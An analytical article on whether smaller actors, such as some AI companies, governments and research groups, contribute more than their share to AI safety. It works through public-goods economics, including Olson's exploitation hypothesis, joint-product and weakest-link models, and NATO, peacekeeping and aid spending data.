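# Smaller actors that contribute more than their share to AI safety

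## The prediction that small actors free-ride, and what would count against it

AI safety is the effort to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence systems. It includes research into how AI models behave, tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards in commercial products, and agreements on common standards. Companies, governments, universities and nonprofits all pay for some of this work, in very unequal amounts, and much of the benefit goes to people who paid nothing. Economists have long predicted that in such circumstances the largest members of a group carry more than their proportional share of the cost, and the small members leave it to them.

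Some smaller actors in AI safety appear to contribute more than their share. Candidates include Anthropic, an American company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, the governments of the United Kingdom and Singapore, and several nonprofit and university research groups. A smaller actor is one with clearly fewer resources than the largest members of its own class (firms, states or research organisations) at the date in question. To judge whether these actors contribute more than their share, we need an exact statement of the prediction and a way to measure a share.

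### Which parts of AI safety are public goods

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) sorts goods by these two properties. Oil is a private good because the owner of a reserve can keep others out and each barrel can be burned only once. A satellite network is a club good because its operator can exclude non-subscribers, but one more subscriber takes nothing from the rest. Ocean fish are open to everyone, but each catch leaves fewer for others. A stable climate has both properties, so it is a public good.

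Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it, and it requires no bad faith. A company that develops and publishes a test for dangerous capabilities bears the whole cost, while its competitors can use the test for free, so each company has a reason to leave the work to others. Blomquist and colleagues argue, by analogy with climate policy and public health, that if every company reasons this way, total investment falls below the level that would serve them all best. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes the same incentive and points out that it can block safety measures even when everyone agrees they would help.

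Published research fits the definition well. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) applies the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that private actors invest less in ideas than society would prefer, because others can copy them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that research has fixed costs that someone must pay before there are any results, and concludes that exploratory safety research is probably in short supply. Evaluation methods, testing frameworks and shared standards also fit, because many organisations can use them at once, and a standard becomes more useful as more organisations adopt it.

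However, the inputs to safety work, including computing power, money and specialised researchers, are scarce. A researcher hired by one laboratory is unavailable to others. A developer can also withhold a safety technique, at least for a time, and may have commercial reasons to do so, because some safety work also makes models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which can help people oversee a system but also help them build a more powerful and riskier one.

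A company that makes its own product safer keeps part of the benefit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer chatbot. An agency that trains its chatbot to stop giving unqualified legal advice protects only itself, while safety training by the provider improves the model for every agency. In Tsoy's analysis, competition generally pushes the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the provider may invest too little because its fees do not capture the full value of its work. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks, so it does not show how much a developer would spend to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm third parties.

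An output that everyone can use may still especially benefit its producer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) identifies research products and information that developers would themselves benefit from sharing widely. A benefit that only the contributor gets, such as reputation or easier hiring, is called a private return.

### Why the large member pays

The economist Mancur Olson published the argument about group size in 1965. It begins with the member that values the public good most. As Olson explained in *collective action* (2008), an entry in a dictionary of economics, that member will buy some of the good even if nobody helps, because its own gain exceeds the cost. Everyone else then receives the same amount automatically, so a member that would have bought less on its own has no reason to add anything. Olson called this the "exploitation of the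 great by the small". The resulting prediction, known as the exploitation hypothesis, is that large members of a group bear a more than proportional share of a public good's cost.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied the argument to states. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that face the same costs. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy ten units of defence and Little Atlantis four. Once they are allies, each enjoys all fourteen units, and the last few are worth less to either country than they cost, so both cut back. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the total reaches ten. That is still more than the four units Little Atlantis wanted, so it cuts its contribution to nothing.

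That extreme result ignores the effect of spending on a country's remaining income, but a milder version holds without this simplification. Suppose the two countries have the same tastes and the same income per head, but Big Atlantis has twice the population and pays exactly twice as much. One more unit of defence protects everyone in both countries, so it is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis as to Little Atlantis, yet it costs either of them the same. Big Atlantis will want to buy more, or Little Atlantis less, and the proportional split breaks down. The total also ends up too small, because each country counts only its own benefit when deciding how much to buy.

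In this theory, the "larger" member is the one that places the higher absolute value on the good, and national output is a proxy for that value. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that a country may value defence more than its output would suggest if it borders an enemy or has a stronger ideological commitment. A small actor that cares intensely about AI safety could therefore count as "larger" in this theory. Later researchers modelled this possibility formally.

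Two assumptions in Olson and Zeckhauser's model of alliances make it less certain that the model applies to AI. The first is that no ally considers how the others will react when it sets its contribution. Olson and Zeckhauser thought this was reasonable for NATO but doubtful for a small group of competing firms, and the leading AI developers are such a group. The second is that all contributions add up to a single total. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety goods work differently, since one breakthrough in proving that software behaves as intended could benefit everyone, and one careless developer could endanger everyone. A small actor might supply the breakthrough alone, but no amount of its own spending would make a rival careful.

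### The NATO test

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the prediction on fourteen NATO members. They ranked the members by gross national product (GNP), a measure of national output close to today's GDP, and by the percentage of GNP each spent on defence in 1964. The United States ranked first on both lists, spending 9.0 per cent of GNP on defence, and Luxembourg ranked last on both, spending 1.7 per cent.

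The rank correlation between the lists was 0.49, where 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other. The result passed the usual 5 per cent threshold in a one-tailed test, which checks only for a relationship in the predicted direction. Data for 1960 gave a correlation of 0.635. Differences in income per head did not explain the pattern.

A correlation of 0.49 allows large exceptions. Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the fourteen and the second-highest defence share. Without Portugal, the correlation between the published ranks rises to about 0.73. Turkey ranked tenth by output and fifth by share, while West Germany, the second-largest economy, ranked only sixth by share.

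Part of the problem is how contributions were measured. Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola for its own aims, not NATO's. Olson and Zeckhauser had no objective way to separate spending on such a war from a contribution to the alliance, so they counted all of it. Their explanation for Portugal is plausible, but it cannot be confirmed from the data.

They also found that the pattern reversed for NATO's common depots and pipelines, which members paid for according to negotiated percentages. Smaller economies tended to give larger shares of their income (the correlation between the size of the economy and the share given was −0.538). Under such an agreement, a country that pays a tenth of the cost gets the whole facility. The depots and pipelines were also in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, most of them smaller allies. Evidently,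 both cost-sharing rules and private returns can affect contributions more than size does. Later studies of alliances found further exceptions.

### Overcontribution as a ratio

An actor overcontributes when it gives a larger share of its resources than the larger members of its group do. This share is the actor's contribution divided by its resources. A hypothetical group of three shows how much a ranking by share can differ from a ranking by amount.

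| Actor | Resources | Contribution | Share of own resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Medium | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| Small | 50 | 5 | 10% |

The small actor contributes the largest share of its own resources but the smallest amount. It holds about 3 per cent of the group's resources and pays about 14 per cent of the total cost. If the large actor raised its contribution from 2 to 3 per cent of its resources, the extra 10 units would be twice the small actor's whole contribution. A high ratio of contribution to resources is evidence of relative effort, but it does not establish who contributes most to safety, since amounts differ and some organisations achieve more per unit of money than others.

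An actor can overcontribute and still give less than would be best for everyone. The theory predicts that the group as a whole provides too little, so even the small actor in the table might give too little.

### Three questions for every case

Whether a contribution is large for an actor's size depends on how size is measured. In 1964 Turkey was tenth of the fourteen allies by output and last by output per head, but its population, calculated from those figures, was about 31 million, the sixth largest. An AI company's size can likewise be measured by revenue, capital from investors, staff or computing power, and it may be small by one measure and large by another. A fair comparison uses the same measure for every member of the group, at the same date. If a company grows several-fold in a year, an old ratio of contribution to size may no longer describe it.

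The organisation that does the work may be spending someone else's money. A nonprofit spends its donors' gifts, a university may spend a public grant, and a government spends taxes. A company can recover some of its costs from customers. In Tsoy's model, for example, safety training raises the fee that a provider can negotiate. If a wealthy foundation pays for a small group's research, the group may deserve credit for the research, but the foundation makes the financial sacrifice. Counting the same money as a contribution by both would overstate the field's generosity.

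One test of a contribution is how much remains after subtracting the private return and any risk the contributor itself creates. Portugal's defense spending as a share of GNP would shrink if one could remove the cost of the war in Angola. But Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledged that Portugal's forces might still have strengthened NATO, so the deduction lowers the estimate of Portugal's sacrifice more than the estimate of what its allies gained. Likewise, when a company's safety research also attracts customers and staff, subtracting that return lowers the estimate of the company's sacrifice more than the estimate of what others gain.

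Risk calls for a different deduction because it reduces the benefit to everyone else. A developer may publish valuable safety research and also train models that add to the danger. Blomquist and colleagues also warn of "safety-washing", the use of safety language to describe advances in capability. These deductions apply equally to Anthropic and every other developer. Reliable figures for them rarely exist, and often one can establish only whether they would raise or lower the result.

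### What an exception can prove

Olson and Zeckhauser predicted only that larger members would contribute disproportionately "on the average" and with other things equal. In *Olson's exploitation hypothesis in a public good economy*, Buchholz and Sandler (2016) explain that the prediction requires members to have the same preferences and the same productivity, meaning the amount of the public good that each produces per unit of money. A small actor with a high ratio may differ from the others in one of these respects. The 1964 data included such an actor, Portugal, and the correlation was still positive.

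If this defence assumes that every generous small actor cared more than the others, and the only evidence is the generosity itself, then no observation could count against the theory. Olson and Zeckhauser came close to this problem when they assumed that countries' preferences had already been revealed.

Stronger evidence against the hypothesis would be a group whose small members regularly gave larger shares than its big ones, even though they did not value the good more relative to their size, produce it more efficiently or gain more privately from giving. Striking cases alone cannot supply that evidence, because people notice the small actors that give a great deal and overlook the many that give nothing. Such cases can still help explain why particular actors depart from the prediction, if the evidence about their values, private returns and productivity comes from something other than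 the size of their contributions.

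## Why a small actor can rationally pay more: values, private returns and efficiency

A small actor can rationally contribute more than its share if it values the public good more than larger actors do, benefits privately from contributing, or produces the good more efficiently. Buchholz and Sandler modeled differences in income, preferences and productivity, first separately and then working against each other.

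### The model

The actors can be people, companies or countries. Each has an income, w, and divides it between private consumption, x, and a contribution to the public good, z. Together the contributions produce an amount G of the public good. An actor's productivity is p. Its utility, a measure of how well off it is, rises with both x and G.

As in Olson and Zeckhauser's model, each actor takes the others' contributions as given, and nobody bargains or makes promises. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of contributions in which no actor can gain by changing only its own. Contributions cannot be negative, so an actor that already enjoys more of the good than it would have bought gives nothing, since it cannot sell the surplus. Buchholz and Sandler assume that an actor never wants less of x or G when it grows richer. Under this and some standard technical assumptions, there is exactly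 one equilibrium.

Their numerical examples use the utility function x·G^a, where x is an actor's remaining consumption, G is the total amount of the public good, and a measures how much the actor cares about that good. An actor that contributes at all gives until x = G/(a·p). If a and p both equal 1, it stops when its remaining consumption equals the total amount of the public good. If a or p is higher, it stops later and keeps less for itself.

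### Differences in income, preference and productivity

Suppose three actors have incomes of 1, 2 and 3, and a and p equal 1 for each. The two richer actors each keep an amount equal to G, so they contribute 2 − G and 3 − G. These contributions must add up to G, which gives G = 5/3. The richest actor therefore pays 4/3 and the middle one 1/3. The poorest pays nothing because its income is less than the 5/3 of public good it receives for free.

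This is a small example of Olson's exploitation hypothesis, although the word "exploitation" is misleading in one respect. The free-rider contributes nothing but is still the worst off, with a utility of 15/9 compared with 25/9 for each contributor.

Differences in preferences or productivity can also produce unequal contributions. When three actors each have an income of 1 and their preference weights are 1/2, 3/4 and 1, they contribute 0, 1/5 and 2/5. When their incomes and preferences are equal but their productivities are 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, they spend 0, 1/6 and 4/9. The most productive actor then ends up worst off, because all three enjoy the same amount of the public good, G, and that actor has the least left to consume. Buchholz and Sandler call this the "curse of being more productive".

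The exploitation hypothesis can fail when preference or productivity falls as income rises. Buchholz and Sandler again use incomes of 1, 2 and 3, but give the poorest actor a preference weight of 1, the middle one 1/3 and the richest 1/6. The poorest now pays the most and the richest pays nothing. A parallel example makes preferences equal again and uses 1, 1/3 and 1/6 as the actors' productivities instead.

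| Incomes 1, 2 and 3 | Poorest spends | Middle spends | Richest spends | Public good, G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differ only in income | 0 | 1/3 (17% of income) | 4/3 (44%) | 5/3 |
| Poorest cares most | 2/5 (40%) | 1/5 (10%) | 0 | 3/5 |
| Poorest is most productive | 4/9 (44%) | 1/3 (17%) | 0 | 5/9 |

The last row gives the middle actor's spending as 1/3, correcting the 1/6 printed in Buchholz and Sandler's paper. The actor's income is 2 and they give its consumption as 5/3, which leaves 1/3 for spending. Only 1/3 is consistent with their total of 5/9.

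When the two richer actors care less about the public good, its supply falls by almost two thirds, from 5/3 to 3/5. The poorest actor becomes the largest contributor partly because the others have stopped contributing, so its high share comes with a much smaller total.

The stopping rule also shows how large an advantage a small actor needs. Rearranging it gives the share of income an actor contributes as 1 − G/(a·p·w). Everyone faces the same G, so the ranking by share depends only on the product of preference weight, productivity and income. An actor with a tenth of its rival's income will overcontribute only if its preference weight times its productivity is more than ten times the rival's. Three times the preference weight and four times the productivity would be enough. The exact threshold would differ under other utility functions, but caring slightly more is not enough when the income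 gap is large.

An actor's productivity affects how much it contributes by changing what the other actors do. An actor on its own with a preference weight of 1 would spend half its income on the good, however productive it was. But in a group, the less efficient members get more of the good from each dollar an efficient member spends than from each dollar of their own, so they leave that member to provide it.

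### The joint-product model

A contribution often brings a private return as well. Cornes and Sandler (1984), in *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, analysed purchases that produce a private and a public output together. Suppose a company pays for a safety evaluation and publishes the results. The public output is knowledge that anyone can use, and the private output might be a better reputation with customers. The company will keep buying evaluations until the cost of another one equals the combined value to the company of the extra reputation and knowledge.

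Buchholz and Sandler use a simpler version. They write utility as v(x, G) + b·h(z), where v is the ordinary benefit from consumption x and the public good G, and b·h(z) is the private return. h rises with the actor's own contribution z, but each further unit adds less. b measures how strong the private return is for that actor. Among otherwise identical actors, those with a higher b contribute more. Mathematically, a private return works like a stronger preference for the public good, even if the actor cares only about reputation.

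A hypothetical example, not taken from either paper, shows how this can reverse the exploitation hypothesis. A small actor has an income of 1 and a large one has an income of 10. Both have productivity 1 and the utility function x + a·ln G + b·ln z. The preference weight a is 0.1 for the small actor and 1 for the large one, so they care equally about the good relative to their size. Contributing one more unit reduces an actor's consumption by one unit and adds a/G + b/z to its utility.

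With no private returns (b = 0 for both), the small actor would stop buying once G reached 0.1, and the large one would stop at 1. The large actor therefore pays for the whole unit, which takes a tenth of its income, and the small one pays nothing.

If only the small actor has a private return, b = 0.2, the large actor still wants a total of 1 and will make up whatever is missing. With G fixed at 1, the small actor contributes until 0.1 + 0.2/z = 1, which gives z = 0.22, and the large actor supplies the other 0.78. The small actor now gives 22 per cent of its income and the large one 8 per cent.

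Nearly all of the small actor's contribution comes from the private return. It would still give 0.20 if it did not care about the public good. The small actor contributes far more than its share, but the total does not change, and the main effect is to save the large actor 0.22.

The result changes if the large actor also has a private return. The table gives three cases in which the small actor's private return rises from zero to 0.2.

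| Large actor's b | Large actor gives before | Small actor gives after | Large actor gives after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.22 (22% of income) | 0.78 (8%) | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.22 (22%) | 1.02 (10%) | 1.24 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.21 (21%) | 2.93 (29%) | 3.14 |

In the last row, the large actor's private return is ten times the small one's, in proportion to their incomes, and the large actor again gives the greater share. The two shares are equal when the large actor's b is about 1.18. The small actor therefore overcontributes because its private return is large for its size. This explanation would fail if the reputation or recruitment gained from safety work were worth ten times as much to a company with ten times the income.

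The logarithm exaggerates the value of the first small amount of private return, making it so high that any actor with b above zero contributes something. With a different function, an actor with a weak private return might contribute nothing.

### Crowding out

When the small actor gives 0.22, the large actor cuts its own contribution by 0.22. This crowding out is complete because the utility function makes an extra unit of consumption worth the same to the large actor however much it already has, so it spends everything it saves on itself. Cornes and Sandler derived the same one-for-one offset for a purely public good when changes in real income do not affect how much of it an actor wants.

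Crowding out is usually incomplete when income does matter. In the earlier example of three actors with incomes of 1, 2 and 3, where the poorest cares most, if an outside donor supplies 0.1 of the public good, the two contributors cut their payments by a combined 0.08. The total rises by only 0.02, from 0.60 to 0.62. The contributors take part of the benefit as consumption and part as a larger G. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) analysed how far private contributions are crowded out when a government supplies part of the good.

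Moving money between contributors may not change the total they contribute. Cornes and Sandler discuss the economist Peter Warr's finding that the distribution of income does not affect the supply of a purely public good. If the middle actor in the same example transfers 0.1 to the poorest, the poorest then contributes 0.5 and the middle actor 0.1, so G stays at 0.6 and each consumes what it did before. The poorest actor's measured contribution rises from 40 to 45 per cent of its income, although nobody sacrifices more. The result holds only while both actors keep contributing and neither has a private return.

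Crowding out is weaker when the large actor gets a private return, because it would lose some of that return by cutting its contribution. In the table of private returns, the large actor offsets all of the small actor's contribution when its own b is 0, about 80 per cent when b is 0.2 and about 32 per cent when b is 2.

Cornes and Sandler also showed that crowding out can reverse if the public output makes the private output more valuable, a relationship they call complementarity. For example, a developer might earn more trust from a good test result if other organisations had already paid to make the test credible. Their spending could then lead the developer to spend more. The formula v(x, G) + b·h(z) excludes this possibility because its private return depends only on the actor's own contribution.

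### When contributions do not simply add up

The calculations so far assume that G is the sum of what everyone supplies. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared this with two other rules. How much of the good everyone gets depends on the smallest individual contribution under the weakest-link rule and on the largest under the best-shot rule. He found that underprovision tends to be much milder under the weakest-link rule than under the sum, and worse under the best-shot rule than under the sum.

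All three rules have counterparts in AI safety. Searching a widely used model for dangerous flaws is roughly additive, as long as searchers don't keep finding the same ones. A method for detecting deception by AI models is closer to a best-shot good, because everyone can adopt the most reliable method and the second-best adds little. Protecting models from theft resembles a weakest-link good if several developers hold equally dangerous models, since a thief needs to break into only the least secure company. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), which summarizes a literature review by de Neufville and Seth Baum, likewise distinguishes problems that depend mainly on one actor's effort from those that require the efforts of many.

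The two-actor example has a different result under each rule. The large actor has no private return here, and the small actor's private return rises from zero to 0.2. The weakest-link rule allows a range of equilibria because nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort. The table uses the equilibrium that provides the most of the good.

| Rule | Small and large give before | Small and large give after | Public good before | Public good after |
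|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 and 1 | 0.22 and 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| Best shot | 0 and 1 | 0.20 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weakest link | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Under the best-shot rule, the small actor's contribution of 0.20 produces only a private return. The large actor has already made a bigger effort and does not reduce it, so the small contribution neither replaces nor adds anything. A small research group can still supply the best shot if it is productive enough to overtake the large actor, or if the large actor does not try.

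In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied the three rules to the reliability and security of computer systems. In his model, when effort is additive or best-shot, the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. That actor may not have the lowest cost, although society would be better off if the lowest-cost actor did the work. For example, a large developer with a great deal at stake might carry out research that a university group could have done for less, when it would do better to pay the university to do it.

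Under the weakest-link rule, the small actor's private return triples the supply of the good. Its low contribution had limited the supply, and once it gives more, the large actor gains by matching it. Both give 0.3, which is 30 per cent of the small actor's income and 3 per cent of the large actor's. Whenever a good requires equal amounts from everyone, the smaller member gives a larger share of its income. In practice, a bigger company has more staff and computers to protect, which would narrow the difference. If the large actor were the weakest link, extra effort by the small one would not increase the supply.

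Varian also found that under the weakest-link rule, adding participants makes a system less reliable when their costs differ, because each new participant raises the chance that at least one has a high cost of taking care. By the same reasoning, each new company capable of building a dangerous model could lower the level of protection.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that self-interested AI developers will take significantly less care than is efficient, because a careless developer can push most of the cost onto its competitors. Hirshleifer found that the weakest-link rule makes underprovision less severe, but the shortfall can still be large. In Varian's version of the rule, safety depends on the actor with the least to gain from care relative to its cost, and that actor may gain very little.

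*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) compared all three rules in a laboratory experiment in which participants contributed in sequence. As the theory predicts, free-riding was least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. Many real goods fall between these extremes. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) extends the theory to intermediate cases, in which low or high contributions count for more than others without deciding the outcome alone.

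### Who commits first

In the Nash equilibria used so far, all the actors choose at the same time. Varian also considered the case where one actor chooses first and the other can see that choice. The first actor may then do little and leave the rest to the second.

If the large actor in the two-actor example can commit first, with an additive good and no private returns, it gains by giving nothing when the small actor's preference weight exceeds about 0.37. The large actor's utility is 9 if it contributes 1. If it commits to giving nothing, the small actor will supply an amount equal to its own preference weight. At a weight of 0.1, the large actor's utility would then be only 7.7, so it prefers to contribute. At a weight of 0.5, its utility would be 9.3, so it prefers to leave everything to the small actor. The small actor would then spend half its income, and the supply of the good would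 fall from 1 to 0.5.

A larger actor may free-ride on a small one known to care strongly about safety. But the larger actor must convince others that it won't step in later. If they expect it to, the small actor has no reason to pay for the whole public good now.

Even identical actors can contribute unequally because of what they expect from each other. Cornes and Sandler describe a case in which two actors with the same income and tastes contribute very different amounts. One expects little from its partner and contributes a lot, while the other sees this and contributes little. Each is responding sensibly to the other, and the arrangement is stable. An organisation that began safety work early might contribute a large share for this reason, even if it doesn't care more or work more efficiently than organisations that started later.

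### What the explanations predict for AI safety

An organisation's mission corresponds to the preference weight in the model. If its leaders want to prevent AI disasters for their own sake, they will give up more income for a given improvement in safety. A favourable regulatory position is a private return, like reputation and easier hiring. A company gains such a position if, for example, a government bases new rules on practices the company already follows. Expertise corresponds to productivity. Blomquist and colleagues observe that the expertise needed to develop and apply safety knowledge remains concentrated in particular institutions and regions, which gives some small organisations an advantage that others with larger budgets cannot quickly buy.

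These explanations lead to different expectations when circumstances change. The table assumes that contributions add up and that only one explanation applies at a time.

| Change | Mission | Private return | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others contribute more | Gives less | Hardly changes | Gives less |
| Outsiders can no longer see the contribution | No change | Gives less if the return is reputation | No change |
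| Others become equally skilled | Gives less if others then do more | Hardly changes | Loses its reason to give more than others |
| The law requires everyone to do the same | Continues | Loses the advantage over rivals | Continues while its skill is scarce |

As the first row shows, an actor in the model that cares about the total amount of safety can spend less once others spend more, even though people tend to associate a sincere mission with persistence. An actor that cares about its reputation has much less reason to cut back. If other organisations raised the total from 1 to 2 in the two-actor example, the small actor with the private return would cut its contribution only from 0.22 to 0.21. Continued spending after a larger rival joins in is therefore weak evidence of a mission. The prediction that a committed actor will cut back also depends on how contributions combine. Under the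 weakest-link rule, it would do more if its rivals raised their standards.

An actor's preference for work that bears its name is a clearer test of reputation as a motive. An actor that seeks safety itself should also be willing to fund unglamorous work, share methods without credit and pay another organisation that can do the job better. This test works less well for recruitment as a motive, because prospective employees may learn about work that the public never sees.

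A change in the share of income an actor gives as it grows is a poor test of whether its values have changed. With the utility function x·G^a, an actor whose income grows while everything else stays the same gives a rising share of it. In the example with x + a·ln G, an actor that pays for the whole good gives a fixed amount, so its share falls as its income grows. A growing company that spends a smaller proportion on safety may have changed its values, or it may have had preferences like those in the second example all along.

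Mission and private return can also depend on each other. If skilled researchers prefer to work for a company that takes safety seriously, their values give the company a private return on safety spending, since it helps with hiring. The company might then spend heavily on safety even if its owners cared only about profit. Owners who do care about safety can afford to spend more if the spending also helps them hire. The fact that a company benefits from its safety work therefore does not show that it would stop without the benefit.

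All of these predictions treat safety as a single good. *International Security, Multiple Public Good Provisions, and The Exploitation Hypothesis* (2013) drops the equivalent assumption about defence and divides it into self-protection, which makes a disaster less likely, and self-insurance, which reduces the loss if one occurs. Simulations with this division matched the actual pattern of NATO spending much better than the conventional exploitation model did. AI safety can be divided in a similar way, into preventing dangerous behaviour by a model and preparing to limit the damage. Two actors that appear to contribute unequally to the same good may therefore partly be contributing to different ones.

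## Small states that paid more than their share for defence, aid and peacekeeping

Governments have shared the costs of defence, peacekeeping and foreign aid for decades, and they publish what they spend. Several small states have given a larger share of their national output than much bigger partners did. Researchers can use the published figures to check whether these states are rare exceptions to the exploitation hypothesis or whether a state's size is a poor predictor of the share it gives.

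### Defence against a nearby threat

In 2000 Greece spent 3.6 per cent of its GDP on defence and Turkey 3.7 per cent. The United Kingdom and Germany, much richer NATO allies, spent 2.4 and 1.5 per cent. Buchholz and Sandler attribute the high Greek and Turkish shares to the old quarrel between the two countries. This fits the joint-product model, since each government spent to protect its own country and the alliance gained whatever deterrence resulted.

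Greece and Turkey contributed more than their share to NATO, measured by defence spending as a share of GDP, but the alliance may not have gained much from it. Sandler and Murdoch (2000), in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, judged that the forces the two countries were building up on the divided island of Cyprus largely benefited only the country that paid for them. When two allies arm against each other, both spend a larger share of GDP on defence, but the other members are hardly any safer. Subtracting the benefits Greece and Turkey kept for themselves would remove a good part of their extra contribution.

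Israel has spent a larger share of its GDP on defence than its ally the United States, by an even wider margin: 23 per cent against 7.7 per cent in 1970, and 5.2 per cent against 3.5 per cent in 2014. Buchholz and Sandler give two reasons. Israel values defence highly because it has fought wars with the states around it. It is also more productive at defending its own region than the United States, which has to send forces a long way, and it has adapted its weapons to desert fighting. However, Israel would need to defend itself with or without an ally, so its spending is weak evidence of how much productivity alone can raise a small state's contribution.

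Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia, which all border Russia, now spend the largest shares of GDP on defence in NATO. *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (Bayer, 2026) reports NATO's 2026 estimates, released that July. The table's figure for Slovenia comes from *Defence Spending* (2026), a review by ICDS, a research centre in Estonia.

| Country | Core defence spending in 2026, % of GDP |
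|---|---|
| Lithuania | 5.33 |
| Estonia | 5.1 |
| Latvia | 4.92 |
| Poland | 4.68 |
| Greece | 3.65 |
| United States | 3.17 |
| Germany | 2.69 |
| United Kingdom | 2.56 |
| France | 2.22 |
| Belgium | 2.0 |
| Slovenia | 1.61 |

Small economies rank both high and low among NATO members for defence spending as a share of GDP. In 2025 the three members that missed NATO's old target of 2 per cent were Albania, Slovenia and the Czech Republic, none of them large. A member's distance from Russia predicts its rank much better than its size does.

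Estonia and Poland each spent 1.9 per cent of GDP on the military in 2014, according to World Bank figures cited by Buchholz and Sandler. Both countries have since more than doubled that share, though they are still small next to the United States. The sharpest increases came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026).

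The threat changed, but President Trump also pressed the allies to spend more. In 2025 they agreed to reach 5 per cent of GDP by 2035, with 3.5 per cent for core defence and 1.5 per cent for related purposes such as cybersecurity. Belgium and Portugal faced the same target and the same pressure but still spend about 2 per cent. The threat therefore probably explains much of the difference between countries, even if American pressure explains part of the general rise.

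In 2000, Sandler and Murdoch calculated how NATO's burden would be shared if Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined, assuming that new members would keep spending the same share of GDP on defence. They concluded that the larger allies would carry more of the burden for the smaller ones. But the Baltic states, which joined in 2004, now spend the three highest shares of GDP in the alliance. A country's share in one year can be a poor guide to its share after the threat has changed.

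In absolute terms, the Baltic contribution is still small. *5 proc. nieaktualne. Tymi "wojennymi danymi" Tusk już nie chce się chwalić*, an article on the Polish news site naTemat, puts the three countries' combined planned defence spending for 2027 at €7.9 billion, against about €46 billion for Poland. BB.lv's *Латвия среди новых лидеров НАТО* (2026), which summarises the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, gives almost €140 billion for Germany. A 6 per cent increase in Germany's budget would equal the Baltic total.

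### Peacekeeping, aid and climate

A peacekeeping mission in a distant country does little to protect the state that sends the troops. Sandler and Murdoch regard its main benefit, greater stability, as a public good for all nations, including those that contribute nothing. The exploitation hypothesis should therefore fit peacekeeping better than border defence. Yet Buchholz and Sandler report that Shimizu and Sandler (2003) found that Denmark gave the largest share of GDP to peacekeeping of any NATO ally in 2000, although its GDP ranked 13th among the 18 allies. The Netherlands, Italy and Norway came next.

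Buchholz and Sandler explain Denmark's position by its preferences. They found no evidence that some allies' soldiers are better trained for peacekeeping than others, which counts against productivity as the explanation, and they point to political attitudes and the balance of power within the smaller countries. This evidence is weaker than in the Baltic case, because anyone can observe a border with Russia, but an observer may infer Denmark's enthusiasm for peacekeeping from the same spending it is supposed to explain. A small ally might also hope that peacekeeping will earn it goodwill in Washington, which would be a private return.

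Foreign aid raises the same difficulty. Buchholz and Sandler treat it as a public good for all the countries that care about poorer ones, because a donor that wants poverty to fall benefits when somebody else pays. The United Nations has a target for rich countries of 0.7 per cent of national income, and the few that have met it include Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark. Buchholz and Sandler note that the three Scandinavian countries give a much larger share of GDP than the United States does, which they attribute to a particular sense of moral obligation. Countries face no penalty for missing the target and can cut aid without weakening their own defences, so this generosity depends on continued support from voters and governments.

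Sandler and Murdoch found no sign that small NATO allies in general made up for low defence spending by giving more to peacekeeping and aid, as Denmark and Norway did. For fifteen members in 1994–97, they added each country's spending on defence, peacekeeping and aid, divided the sum by GDP and compared the ranking with the ranking by size. If small allies had been carrying more of the peacekeeping and aid, counting these should have reduced the larger allies' apparent share of the burden. That share rose very slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Defence budgets are much larger than peacekeeping and aid budgets, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

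Climate policy shows that a country can be generous with one public good and not with another. Germany, a modest defence spender in 2000, has been more ambitious than the United States in cutting greenhouse gases, despite its smaller economy. Buchholz and Sandler put its renewable energy subsidies at about €24 billion in 2015 and link them to the strength of the Green Party. They list Poland, now one of NATO's leading spenders by share of GDP, among the countries reluctant to act on climate, because its electricity depends on cheap coal and switching would be expensive. Both countries pay more readily for goods that they value or can produce cheaply.

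Productivity can also increase the burden on large actors. When governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the United States, Japan and many members of the European Union could switch to substitutes faster than other countries. The treaty required them to make deeper cuts and to finance a fund for countries less able to comply. The most productive actors were also among the richest, so productivity added to the effect of size.

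### Tests on whole alliances

These cases stand out, so they cannot show whether size predicts contributions in general. Several studies have tested whole alliances instead.

Sandler and Murdoch repeated Olson and Zeckhauser's rank test with fifteen NATO members for most years and eighteen for 1999. The correlation between size and defence share was 0.49 in 1964. In the 1990s it ranged from 0.31 in 1990 down to 0.05 in 1996, and it was not statistically significant in any year of the decade. Holding income per head and the length of exposed borders constant did not change this result.

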